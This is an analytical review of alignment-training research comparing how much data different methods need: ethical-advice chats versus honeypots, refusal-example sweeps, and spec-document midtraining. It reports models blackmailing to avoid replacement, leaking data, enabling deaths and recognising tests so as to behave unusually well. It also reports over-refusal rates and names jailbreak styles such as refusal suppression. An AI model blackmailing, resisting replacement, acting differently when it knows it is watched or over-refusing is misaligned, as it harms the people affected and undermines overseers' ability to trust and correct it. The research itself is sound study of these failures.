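Nothing in this conversation threatens the AI, and it has no tools to misuse. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's blackmail mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The advice dataset also consists of chats without tools, yet it nearly eliminated the problem, so the lack of tools can't be the whole explanation. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar transfer outside Anthropic. Training on single-turn chats about dilemmas lowered a Qwen model's average score on agentic misalignment tests from 79.1% to 3.8%.

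The ethical advice data differs from the tests in format and in the AI's role, but the team aimed it at the same failing. They first gave Claude a summary of the problem, that the model would take extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid question is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, and the blackmail test also depends on whether an AI accepts human control.

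One published answer to the blackmail test, from a model trained on this data, reads rather like advice. It lists five options, from blackmailing Kyle to complying, and chooses compliance because the company's leaders have approved the replacement. This is consistent with the model having learned a way of weighing choices and applied it to its own case, though a single answer is only an illustration.

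### How the team made the advice

The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult, moderately high-stakes problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for example by removing background that a real user would not supply.
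5. Sample an answer with added instructions that encourage agreement with the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

Claude Sonnet 4 did this work. The team preferred it to the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to agentic misalignment.

The team ran ablations to find out which steps mattered, removing some steps and training on the resulting data. The complete pipeline gave a misalignment rate of about 1%. Removing step 4 gave a rate of 2%, a difference within the error bars, while removing step 6 gave 19%, just below the untouched model's 22%.

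Kutasov and colleagues describe the last step as a 19-fold reduction in misalignment. That ratio is fragile because its denominator is close to zero. If the true final rate were 2%, the reduction would be 9.5-fold. The difference in percentage points is more stable. At this dose, the complete pipeline removed 21 points of misalignment, while putting the user in the dilemma without having Claude rewrite the answers removed only three.

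### What the 28-fold figure measures

Dividing 85 million tokens by 3 million gives an efficiency ratio, as defined in the previous section, of 28.3 at a misalignment rate of about 1%. At that rate, less than a twentieth of the original misbehaviour remains.

Suppose the advice model's true rate is 2%, which is hard to tell from 1% with these tests. Drawing a straight line between the two honeypot results, with rate and dose both on logarithmic scales, gives a honeypot dose of about 43 million tokens for a 2% rate. The ratio would then be about 14, half of what it is at 1%.

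The results are less informative about easier targets. The improved honeypots reached 3% with about 29 million tokens, but nobody measured how much advice is needed to reach 3%. If more data never hurts, the amount is at most 3 million tokens, which reached 1%. The ratio at 3% is therefore at least 29/3, or about 10, and would be nearly 100 if 300,000 tokens of advice were enough. The lack of measurements at smaller amounts also affects the main figure, the ratio at 1%, which would be 85 if 1 million tokens of advice were enough.

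More fine-tuning data can make a model behave worse, though it is usually reasonable to assume it won't. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on well-behaved examples made them misbehave more on tests from the same domain as the training data. After training on good examples about privacy, a small Llama model was misaligned on 31.2% of the privacy test. Anthropic's advice dataset would have to be tested at two or more additional doses to show whether misalignment falls steadily as the dose increases.

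The efficiency ratio also depends on whether the data is measured in tokens or examples. The first honeypot dataset averaged about 3,000 tokens per transcript, and the power-grid conversation has roughly 1,150. If both are typical, 85 million tokens is about 28,000 honeypot transcripts, and 3 million tokens is about 2,600 advice transcripts. The ratio in examples would then be about 11. Kutasov and colleagues don't give the number of loss tokens, so the ratio in loss tokens is unknown.

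In its one check on dataset size, the team repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts and got similar results. This makes it unlikely that some honeypot variants did better simply because they had more transcripts. The check is weaker support for the 28-fold figure. The team does not name the datasets it retested, and 8,000 transcripts would fit into 3 million tokens only if they averaged 375 tokens, about a third of the length of the published example. Either the advice transcripts are usually much shorter than that example, or the check used a larger advice dataset or none at all.

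### Two changes at once

The main comparison changes both the scenario and how the team produced the answers. The table groups the published results by these two factors.

| How the team produced the answers | AI faces the dilemma (honeypots) | User faces the dilemma (advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled normally, then filtered | 15% at 30 million tokens | not reported |
| Sampled with added instructions | 3% at 29 million; 1% at 85 million | 19% at about 3 million |
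| Sampled with added instructions, then rewritten against the constitution | not reported | 1% at 3 million |

The 28-fold figure compares the 85-million-token result in the second row with the advice result in the third. The table has no honeypot dataset with rewritten answers. If rewriting helps honeypots as much as it helped advice, a few million tokens of them might also reach 1%, and rewriting would account for most of the 28-fold advantage. If it helps them much less, the advice format would account for more of the advantage.

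The second row is a closer match, and there the honeypots did far better, at 3% against 19%. But they also had about ten times as many tokens and different added instructions, so we can't tell which kind of scenario is more efficient when the answers are equally good.

The simplest way to separate the two effects would be to rewrite the honeypot answers using step 6 and train on 3 million tokens of them. A fuller experiment would test both kinds of scenario, with and without rewriting, at three or four doses each. A control for the side effects of synthetic data would also help. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, built one by running nearly the same pipeline twice, once from Claude's constitution and once from a handbook on careful work that doesn't discuss values. Differences between models trained on the two sets can then reasonably be attributed to the constitution's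 content rather than the data's format or writing style.

Selection may have inflated both results. The 3% result comes from the most effective of several added instructions, and the team describes difficult advice as the best of the distant datasets it developed. If the team made these choices using the same three honeypot tests, some of the measured success is luck. Anthropic's researchers also say that trying many variants of a dataset was one of the most important parts of the work, so the token counts leave out the effort spent searching for the final recipes.

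The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing between these two finished datasets for Sonnet 4, because the advice dataset reached about the same score with far fewer training tokens. The 28-fold figure is best read as a comparison of two whole pipelines, and it does not show that advice scenarios are 28 times as efficient as honeypots.

### Testing on something unfamiliar

The team designed the honeypot data to resemble the tests, which gave it an advantage. A model trained on it might score well because its values have improved, or because it has learned what to do in that kind of story. The advice data teaches much less about what to do in those stories, so a tie is more impressive for the advice than for the honeypots. If the honeypots had won, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

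The team ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, on the original Sonnet 4, the advice model, and models trained with about 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. The advice model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on their held-out auditing measures. A table of efficiency ratios would list honeypots as "not reached" on those measures, because neither dose matched the advice data.

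Anthropic also trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from the honeypots it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. This fits the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

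Both honeypot-trained models also often recognised that they were being tested. The system card for Sonnet 4.5, a safety report released with the model, states that it recognised many alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed this awareness about 13% of the time. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the Haiku 4.5 card, in which Anthropic withheld full honeypot results because the model's responses so often mentioned that it was in a test. Training on thousands of invented temptations could plausibly teach a model to recognise such tests, but nobody has shown that it did so here. If it did, honeypot scores would improve partly because the model recognised the tests.

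*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) requires a held-out benchmark to probe the same mechanism of failure as the training data, but in a different domain, in a different task format or with fresh scenarios. It also adds an open-ended audit, in which another AI invents new situations. By the benchmark requirements, Anthropic's three honeypots are a fair held-out test for the advice dataset. They are a much easier test for the synthetic honeypot dataset, which has the same structure as the test.

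It is difficult to judge how far a test is from the training data by reading the two. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on dozens of others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with how much training on one carried over to the other. The best measures based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45. A developer who picks one test because it looks unlike the training data may therefore be badly wrong about how independent it is. Using several different tests reduces that risk.

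Testing on several scenarios also guards against mistaking good behavior in one scenario for good behavior in general. In *From 8B to frontier*, a comparison of models on agentic misalignment scenarios, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs and enabled a death in 11%. An average over scenarios can hide such differences, so a comparison of datasets should also report the rate for each scenario.

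Newer models have saturated the published honeypots, so they are a poor choice for repeating Anthropic's comparison. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the blackmail and corporate espionage honeypots. No model took the harmful action in any of 48 runs, even with ordinary prompting.

### Larger models and other laboratories

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, which are smaller than Anthropic's Opus models. They have applied the techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. The techniques could become less effective, or need changes, as models become more capable. The team measured how the blackmail rate falls as the amount of text about the constitution increases, and found that models trained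 on such documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning. It has not published a comparable dose curve for the advice data.

The recipe also depends on Anthropic's own training software, tests and constitution. The team warns that undocumented details may matter, or that other laboratories' base models may respond differently. The advice data warrants particular caution because Claude wrote the answers and then learned from them. Claude's own rewriting was the step that mattered most, and a weaker model might not do it as well. A model from another company would also learn from answers unlike its own. Lowet and Kurzeja have since tried a version of the recipe, with stories mixed in and Claude Opus 5 as the writer, on a small Qwen model and three other model families.

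## Sweeps over the number of refusal examples

Anthropic measured its full advice dataset at only one dose. Refusal training is easier to study at many doses because a single run can take very little compute. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 2,400 examples in 0.99 GPU-hours. In most published sweeps, safety improves quickly and then levels off, but the dose at which it levels off ranges from a few hundred examples to tens of thousands. Much of that variation comes from which examples the researchers chose and how they tested the result.

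### Levelling off at 1,000 examples

Li and colleagues trained on 600 to 1,800 safety examples, in steps of 200, to decide how many a new dataset should contain. They started with the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it on 52,000 everyday instructions, so it followed requests but had no safety training. The safety examples came from TRIDENT-Edge, a public collection of harmful prompts with safe answers.

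After fine-tuning on 600 refusal examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.75% of 2,000 harmful prompts. The rate was 1.00% after 1,000 examples and 0.70% after 1,800. Over-refusal, measured on 500 harmless prompts that look dangerous, stayed between 11.4% and 13.0% with no clear trend.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model had essentially converged by 1,000 examples. Unsafe answers fell from 55 in 2,000 to 20 and then to 14. The first drop is much too large to be chance, but the second could easily be, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.6% to 1.5% for 20 and 0.4% to 1.2% for 14). The sweep has no zero dose, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came before 600 examples. The team had also tuned the learning rate and batch size on sets of 1,200 examples, which may have favoured doses near that size.

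The harmful test prompts came from the same collection as the training data. The team also tested models on six outside sets of harmful prompts and five of harmless ones. Training on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge gave an average unsafe rate of 2.3%, and training on all 19,000 gave 2.0%, so the unsafe rate also levels off on less familiar prompts. But over-refusal was 52% with the smaller set and 49% with the larger, about four times the rate in the sweep. Some of that gap may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high in these runs.

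The gains from another collection, WildJailbreak, did not level off as soon. Increasing the number of examples from 2,400 to the full 262,000 cut the average unsafe rate from about 18% to 11%, and over-refusal from 37% to 29%. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which probably explains why adding more examples improved both measures.

### A curve that starts flat

The sweep by Guan and colleagues has a different shape. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate reward model. They measured how often the model helped with harmful requests under "refusal suppression", an attack that tells a model to avoid its usual ways of declining. Before DPO, the rate was 34.9%.

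The pairs came from a public preference dataset and from a filtered subset of it in which every prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer.

| Preference pairs | Harmful compliance, original data | Harmful compliance, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (original) or 5,406 (filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
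| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

How many more pairs the original data needs than the filtered data depends heavily on the target compliance rate. Interpolation between the measured doses suggests it needs about 3 times as many to bring compliance down to 29%, 6 times as many to reach 24%, and 18 times as many to reach 13%. The original data never brings compliance near 0.3%. A sweep that stopped at 500 filtered pairs would have greatly underestimated the value of filtering.

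The flat start probably comes more from the number of training steps than from the data. The model made two passes over the data in batches of 256 pairs, so it took about two optimizer steps with 100 pairs, 42 with 5,406, and 490 with the full set. Guan and colleagues warn about this problem, and at the low end the model had hardly trained. Comparing the two datasets at the same number of pairs is fairer because the number of steps is also the same.

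The sweep used three seeds at 100 and 200 pairs and one seed at every larger dose. At the two smaller doses, the standard deviation across seeds averaged about half a percentage point. These doses barely changed the model, so their spread is a poor guide to the spread at 2,000 pairs, where the curve is steep.

The same sweep included three steering methods, which change a model's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights. Two stayed at 34% to 35% at every dose. The third, flow-based steering, beat DPO at 200 filtered pairs, with 27.4% against 33.5%. By 1,000 pairs DPO was ahead, and at 5,406 pairs flow-based steering had improved only to 25.6%. Someone comparing the two methods only at 200 pairs would therefore have chosen the one that gains less from additional data.

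### Choosing better examples

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which safety examples help most when a developer can add only a few. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset. The number of training steps therefore grows by only about 5% from the smallest dose to the largest, which avoids most of the problem in the DPO sweep.

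They sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. In a trial with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. One of their best methods selects only such refusals and spreads them evenly over categories of harm. With no safety data, the model's average harm score was 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding 150 random examples lowered it to 1.48, and adding 150 chosen ones lowered it to 1.19. On a separate set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the success rate was 27.4% with the random examples and 20.4% with the chosen ones.

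Choosing the 150 examples rather than drawing them at random cut successful attacks by a quarter, but the curve is steep at this point, and about 200 random examples would have done as well. The saving was therefore only about 50 examples. Up to 500 examples, the efficiency ratio on the harm score stays between roughly 1.1 and 1.4. At 1,000, the two methods' error ranges overlap. Pham and colleagues also tested seven selection methods, but four of them have only a single result at each dose, so the best score at any dose is partly luck. One of the four scored 1.39 with 100 examples and 1.44 with 150.

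Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to pick the prompts that covered the most safety-related features per word. With 1,200 examples, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks to 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for a random selection. Without the adjustment for length, the method favoured long prompts, and the resulting model did worse than the random baseline on some simple harmful questions. They ran this comparison at one dose, so it doesn't give an efficiency ratio.

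Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), mostly at Alibaba, report a larger saving in *Equilibrate RLHF*. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, another finished assistant, on about 260,000 general examples mixed with different amounts of safety data. They distinguished prompts that are dangerous because of a fact from those that are dangerous because of the user's intent. For example, acetaminophen is a common painkiller, while acetomorphine is heroin. A model that hasn't learned this can't tell which request to refuse, no matter how readily it refuses.

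Safety on intent prompts rose as the team added intent examples, but changed little beyond 3,000. Safety on fact prompts kept rising as they added fact examples, up to 100,000. They needed about 60,000 examples for the best safety with an undivided mix. They report excellent safety with 10,000 fact examples and 3,000 intent examples, or 13,000 in total, which would make the divided mix about 4.6 times as efficient in examples.

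The main results support this less clearly, because the team also used a modified version of DPO with the smaller dataset (14,000 examples, including 1,000 that combine both risks). With this combination, the Qwen model gave 90.8% safe answers on the team's own set of hard prompts from real users, against 76.6% with 60,000 examples and ordinary DPO. On BeaverTails, a public test, the model trained on the larger dataset scored slightly higher, 98.2% to 97.1%. Training on the 60,000 examples also lowered the model's average score on knowledge, reasoning and coding tests from 79.5% to 71.0%, while training on the 14,000 left it at 80.4%. When the team trained the Qwen model on 14,000 examples with each version of DPO, the modified version gave higher safety scores, so the choice of data can't account for the smaller dataset's whole advantage.

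### What surrounds the refusals

Changing the rest of the mix can move the curve even when the number of refusal examples stays the same. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. In one version, they increased the refusal examples to 1,539 but kept only 200 general examples, and the model refused half of 34 harmless prompts. They then kept the 1,539 refusal examples and 280 examples of helping with benign requests fixed, and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%.

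Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. Those rates are 11, 2 and 4 refusals out of 34 prompts. The fall is probably real, but a difference of two prompts is weak evidence for the rise. Menezes and colleagues say the rise could be noise, though they note that it appears in both kinds of harmless prompt they tested. They trained one model at each percentage. Adding general data also more than doubled the size of the training set, so the models with less over-refusal had also trained for more steps.

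The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them with more. The team recommends 40% general data, at which the model refused 15 of the 16 harmful prompts and 3 of the 34 harmless ones.

Li and colleagues targeted over-refusal more directly than general data does, by adding harmless prompts that look harmful, each with a helpful answer. With 1,200 refusal-type safety examples and none of these lookalikes, over-refusal on their own test was 12.0%. It fell to 4.0% with 600 lookalikes and 1.4% with 1,200. The unsafe rate went from 0.85% to 1.10%, or 17 to 22 prompts in 2,000, a difference that chance could explain. The lookalikes are also alignment data, so adding 1,200 of them doubles the dose to 2,400 examples.

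The trade-off is clearer on the outside tests. A model trained on 2,400 safety examples alone over-refused 56% of the time and gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time. With half safety examples and half lookalikes, the rates were 28% and 4.4%. Neither mix is better on both measures, so which is more efficient depends on how many wrongful refusals a developer would accept to prevent one unsafe answer.

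### Plotting the side effect

Drug trials record side effects at each dose because a higher dose can add harm even when it adds no benefit. Over-refusal is a comparable side effect of refusal training, and it often keeps changing after the safety curve flattens.

Kim and Kim (2026) show this in *Refuse without Refusal* by comparing three styles of answer to the same harmful requests: a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), only the reasons why the request is harmful, and the refusal followed by the reasons. They trained four pretrained-only models on 256 to 2,048 safety examples in each style, mixed with everyday instructions. The table gives over-refusal for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmless prompts, counting partial and overly cautious answers as refusals.

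| Safety examples | Refusal only | Reasons only | Refusal, then reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| 512 | 68% | 29% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 33% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 34% | 66% |

The same models complied with at most 6% of direct harmful requests, even at 256 examples. A plot of safety alone would show three nearly flat lines close to zero and give no reason to prefer one style.

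Giving only reasons produced the least over-refusal at every dose on all four models, though the size of the advantage varied. The other two styles changed order as the dose increased on three of the models. On Llama, the stock refusal alone did better than the refusal with reasons at 256 examples but worse from 512 onwards. A comparison at only 256 examples would have identified the best style but not the worst.

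To look for the cause of over-refusal, Kim and Kim also tried adding a stock refusal only to the answers to requests containing the word "shoot", about 51 of the 256. The other answers gave only reasons. The Llama model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, such as ones about photography, down from 88%. Even opening every answer with "Thank you for asking!" raised over-refusal from 35% to 55%. Repeating any fixed opening seems to teach the model to react to surface features of the prompt, so varied wording may matter as much as the number of refusals.

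The DPO sweep reports over-refusal at only one of its doses. Training on 5,406 filtered pairs cut harmful compliance to 0.3% but raised over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts from 47.6% to 69.2%. Without over-refusal rates at smaller doses, the results don't show whether 2,000 pairs would have been a better compromise.

Combining safety and helpfulness into one score can hide a large difference in safety. Li and colleagues use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. A model trained only on harmless lookalikes scores higher (77) than one trained only on safety examples (60), even though it gave unsafe answers to 27% of harmful prompts, compared with 2% for the other model. Plotting safety and helpfulness as separate curves against the same dose lets readers decide how to weigh them.

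### Why the curves flatten early

Pretrained models may already be able to refuse, and training may only make them do so more reliably. Kim and Kim gave pretrained-only models a prompt with safety instructions and a few example answers instead of training them. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4% to 6% of direct harmful requests and Mistral 7B with none. After training on 256 safety examples, the rates were 2% to 3% for Llama and 1% to 5% for Mistral. If a prompt works about as well as this training, the model is probably not learning from the examples what a harmful request is.

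The Portuguese model, by contrast, refused almost nothing before its safety training. In an earlier generation of the model, DPO reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the model still refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. Training directly on written refusals did work. DPO may be much better at strengthening an existing behavior than at creating a new one, but the models and data differ too much from those of Guan and colleagues to be sure. A cleaner test would be to run the same sweep on two similar models, one that refuses when prompted to and one that doesn't. If early flattening comes from an existing ability to refuse, the second model should need considerably more data.

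An easy test can also flatten a curve. Before training, the Qwen model of Guan and colleagues complied with 6.1% of harmful requests put to it directly, 34.9% under refusal suppression and 83.3% under a role-playing attack. A sweep that used only direct requests could have shown a drop of at most 6.1 percentage points. After 256 examples, Kim and Kim's Llama models complied with 2% to 3% of requests on the direct benchmark but 25% to 31% on HarmBench, a harder test. Running every model in a sweep on both kinds of test can reveal this problem. If compliance keeps falling on the harder test after it levels off on the easier one, the plateau comes from the easier test.

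Errors in the automatic check may keep the measured failure rate above zero even when the model gives no harmful answers. On a larger test of 218 harmful prompts, Menezes and colleagues' automatic check counted six of the finished model's answers (2.8%) as failures to refuse, but when they read the six, they found only one harmful. With a check like that, a curve could level off near 3% while the model continued to improve. Reading the remaining failures at the highest doses would reveal this, as would a finer measure such as the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer, which can keep falling after the count of harmful answers reaches zero.

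Some plateaus occur because the model lacks knowledge that the training data can't easily supply. Tan and colleagues suspected that their model lacked facts about dangerous substances and banned material, so they let it look up information and check its own answers. Safety on the fact prompts rose from 72.9% to 90.1% without further safety training. If the lookup accounts for most of that gain, adding refusal examples would have been an inefficient way to teach the model facts such as what acetomorphine is.

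## Two-stage sweeps: documents first, demonstrations second

The refusal sweeps vary one dataset at a time. Some developers now apply alignment data in two stages, first alignment midtraining on documents and then fine-tuning on demonstrations. The misbehaviour rate then depends on both doses, so plotting it fully would take a surface instead of a curve. Testing every combination of five document doses and five demonstration doses would take 25 training runs per seed.

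A two-stage sweep measures only a slice of that surface, so it needs fewer training runs. Researchers hold one dose fixed, vary the other, and repeat the sweep with the fixed dose set to zero. The gap between the two curves shows how much the fixed data changes the effect of the varied data. It doesn't show whether half as much of the fixed data would have worked as well.

### One set of demonstrations, two lessons

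*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reports the largest published sweep of this kind. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. The study's premise is that demonstrations are ambiguous, because several principles could explain the same good answers.

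In a toy experiment, the assistant in the training chats expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A model could infer from these chats that it should prefer affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. The team wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained separate copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The model trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American political positions.

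Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not the cheese chats, showed the intended values less strongly. The effect of a thousand demonstrations therefore depends on which documents came before them.

### Forty-one million tokens of documents

For the safety experiment, the team wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort a model's judgement and why a model with little information about its situation should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations that followed the spec. The team then tested the model on the agentic misalignment evaluation, where it could choose harmful actions such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

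The team compared this pipeline with training on demonstrations alone. Some demonstrations included a reasoning trace, the thinking a model writes before its answer, and others had only the answer. Training on traces follows an earlier method called deliberative alignment.

| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
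| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

These are averages over four training seeds. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations without traces also did better than demonstrations with traces. That could matter to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour and would prefer not to train on that reasoning directly.

In the sweep, Li and colleagues fixed the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. At every dose, models trained on the documents misbehaved less than models trained on demonstrations alone. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many without reasoning traces and about 10 times as many with them.

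Each curve comes from one training seed. The error bands show variation between test scenarios, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. This especially affects the 60-fold figure, because the largest dose is only 64 times the smallest. A 60-fold gap therefore has to compare roughly 1,250 to 1,330 demonstrations with 75,000 to 80,000, and one unlucky run at either end could change the figure a lot.

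At high doses on Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with traces caught up, and both pipelines came close to zero misalignment, so the test can't show whether the documents were still helping. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not add much to heavy training on reasoning, and say harder tests are needed.

### Counting the document tokens

A 40-fold saving in demonstrations leaves out the 41 million tokens of documents that made it possible. Let M be the document tokens, n the number of demonstrations used after the documents, k the saving, and T the average length of a demonstration in tokens. Then:

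- documents, then demonstrations = M + nT
- demonstrations alone = knT
- break-even length = M / ((k − 1)n)

If the 40-fold gap on Qwen2.5-32B compares 80,000 demonstrations with 2,000, the break-even demonstration length is 41 million tokens divided by 78,000 demonstrations, or about 525 tokens. With shorter demonstrations, the two-stage pipeline uses more tokens in total. The team's blog post doesn't give an average length, so the table covers a range. The third row uses the approximate length of Anthropic's published power-grid conversation, and the last uses the average length of its first honeypot transcripts.

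| Tokens per demonstration | 80,000 demonstrations alone | Documents plus 2,000 demonstrations | Ratio of total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24 million | 41.6 million | 0.6 |
| 525 | 42 million | 42 million | 1.0 |
| 1,150 | 92 million | 43.3 million | 2.1 |
| 3,000 | 240 million | 47 million | 5.1 |

Demonstrations would have to average 20,500 tokens before the saving in total tokens reached even 20-fold.

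The break-even length also depends on which part of the curves the gap comes from. A 40-fold gap could equally compare 50,000 demonstrations with 1,250, which raises the break-even to about 840 tokens. For the 10-fold gap with reasoning traces, the break-even is about 570 tokens if the comparison is between 80,000 and 8,000 demonstrations, and more than 3,600 if it is between 12,500 and 1,250. Traces favor the two-stage pipeline by making demonstrations longer, but perhaps not long enough to reach the higher break-even.

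The result is less favourable when counted in loss tokens. If the loss covers whole documents but only the assistant's side of each demonstration, prompt tokens don't count, so the answer and any trace must average 525 tokens together.

Total tokens may still be the wrong thing to minimise. The document corpus is only about 0.002% of the size of Llama 2's pretraining data. If people have to check every demonstration, avoiding 78,000 of them could easily justify generating 41 million tokens of text. The 40-fold figure describes the reduction in demonstrations reasonably well, but it does not apply to the total amount of data.

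### When documents are a shared cost

Whether to count the documents depends on what the developer is deciding. A company that already trains every model on documents about its spec, and wants to choose between two sets of demonstrations, can leave the documents out of the count because they are the same for both options. A company deciding whether to add a document stage should count all of them.

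Document tokens are harder to account for when one set of documents supports several behaviours. If the same 41 million tokens saved 78,000 demonstrations for each of ten behaviours, each behaviour's share would be 4.1 million tokens, and the break-even length would drop to about 53 tokens. But Li and colleagues wrote their safety spec about self-preservation and protecting goals, and tested it on agents facing replacement, so their experiment gives no reason to assign some of the tokens to honesty or privacy. Dividing the tokens among behaviours is easier to justify for a broad constitution, provided that someone measures the saving for each behaviour separately.

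A developer who reuses the documents on a new model doesn't have to write them again, but does have to train the model on them. A team can do this training once for many sets of demonstrations by saving the model after the document stage and starting each demonstration run from that saved model.

The fixed effort also includes failed attempts. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar two-stage pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on chats improved results on all four alignment tests, while the document stage helped on most of them and often added to the gain from chats. However, the researchers spent many weeks of staff time on documents without getting positive results, and early attempts often badly damaged the model's abilities.

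### A stronger comparison arm

An efficiency ratio can look large because the two-stage pipeline is good or because the demonstrations-only pipeline is poor. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released, both trained on demonstrations with reasoning traces. The model also trained on documents had an average misalignment rate of 4.3%, against 12.3% for the other. All of the improvement came from the leaking scenario, where the rate fell from 20.0% to zero. The rate of actions that would let an employee die rose from 4.7% to 8.7%, though with about 300 runs per scenario, that rise is borderline statistically significant.

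De la Fuente and Conmy then trained their own model on about 10,000 of the demonstrations, with no documents. Its misalignment rate was about 2% to 3%, lower than either released model's. They measured it in a different session from the 4.3%, and warn that rates drift between sessions. In one case, an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points shrank to 0.2 when they tested both models together. The result suggests that a better demonstrations-only recipe would shrink the 10-fold saving on this model, though it doesn't prove that documents are unnecessary.

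They also found a drop in capability, which misalignment rates don't measure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the original Qwen3-32B scored about 70%. The released model trained only on demonstrations scored 46.0%, and the one trained on documents first scored 56.6%. Much of the drop came from models that never finished an answer. Claude wrote the demonstrations, and de la Fuente and Conmy think training on another model's reasoning caused the drop.

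Mixing in 2,956 ordinary instructions that Qwen had answered itself brought the score back to 68.7%, with misalignment at 4.0%. In one version of the experiment, this replay data raised the number of optimizer steps from 312 to 404. A comparison of total tokens should therefore include any replay data each pipeline needs to keep the model usable.

### Varying the documents instead

Kutasov and colleagues used the opposite design for Claude's constitution. They varied the amount of document training, then fine-tuned every model on the same generic chats. These chats taught the models to hold a conversation and weren't meant to teach any specific behaviour, so the curve mostly reflects the documents.

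A varied corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, cut the blackmail rate from above 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Because the curve hadn't levelled off, it can't show the lowest rate that documents could reach, or the dose needed to get halfway to that rate.

These figures shouldn't be set beside those for the ethical advice data, which came from a finished assistant and a different mix of tests.

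Kutasov and colleagues caution that in a related plot of models trained on different amounts of constitution text, the smaller corpora weren't random subsets of the larger ones, and their mixtures differed slightly. They expect the effect to be too small to notice. It could matter more if the document types added later were better, because part of the decline would then come from quality instead of quantity. They did find that some types worked better than others, with the most effective being imitations of ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and open-ended discussions of the constitution, such as a student's report on a country's constitution. Training on random subsets of the final corpus would keep differences in document quality from affecting the comparison.

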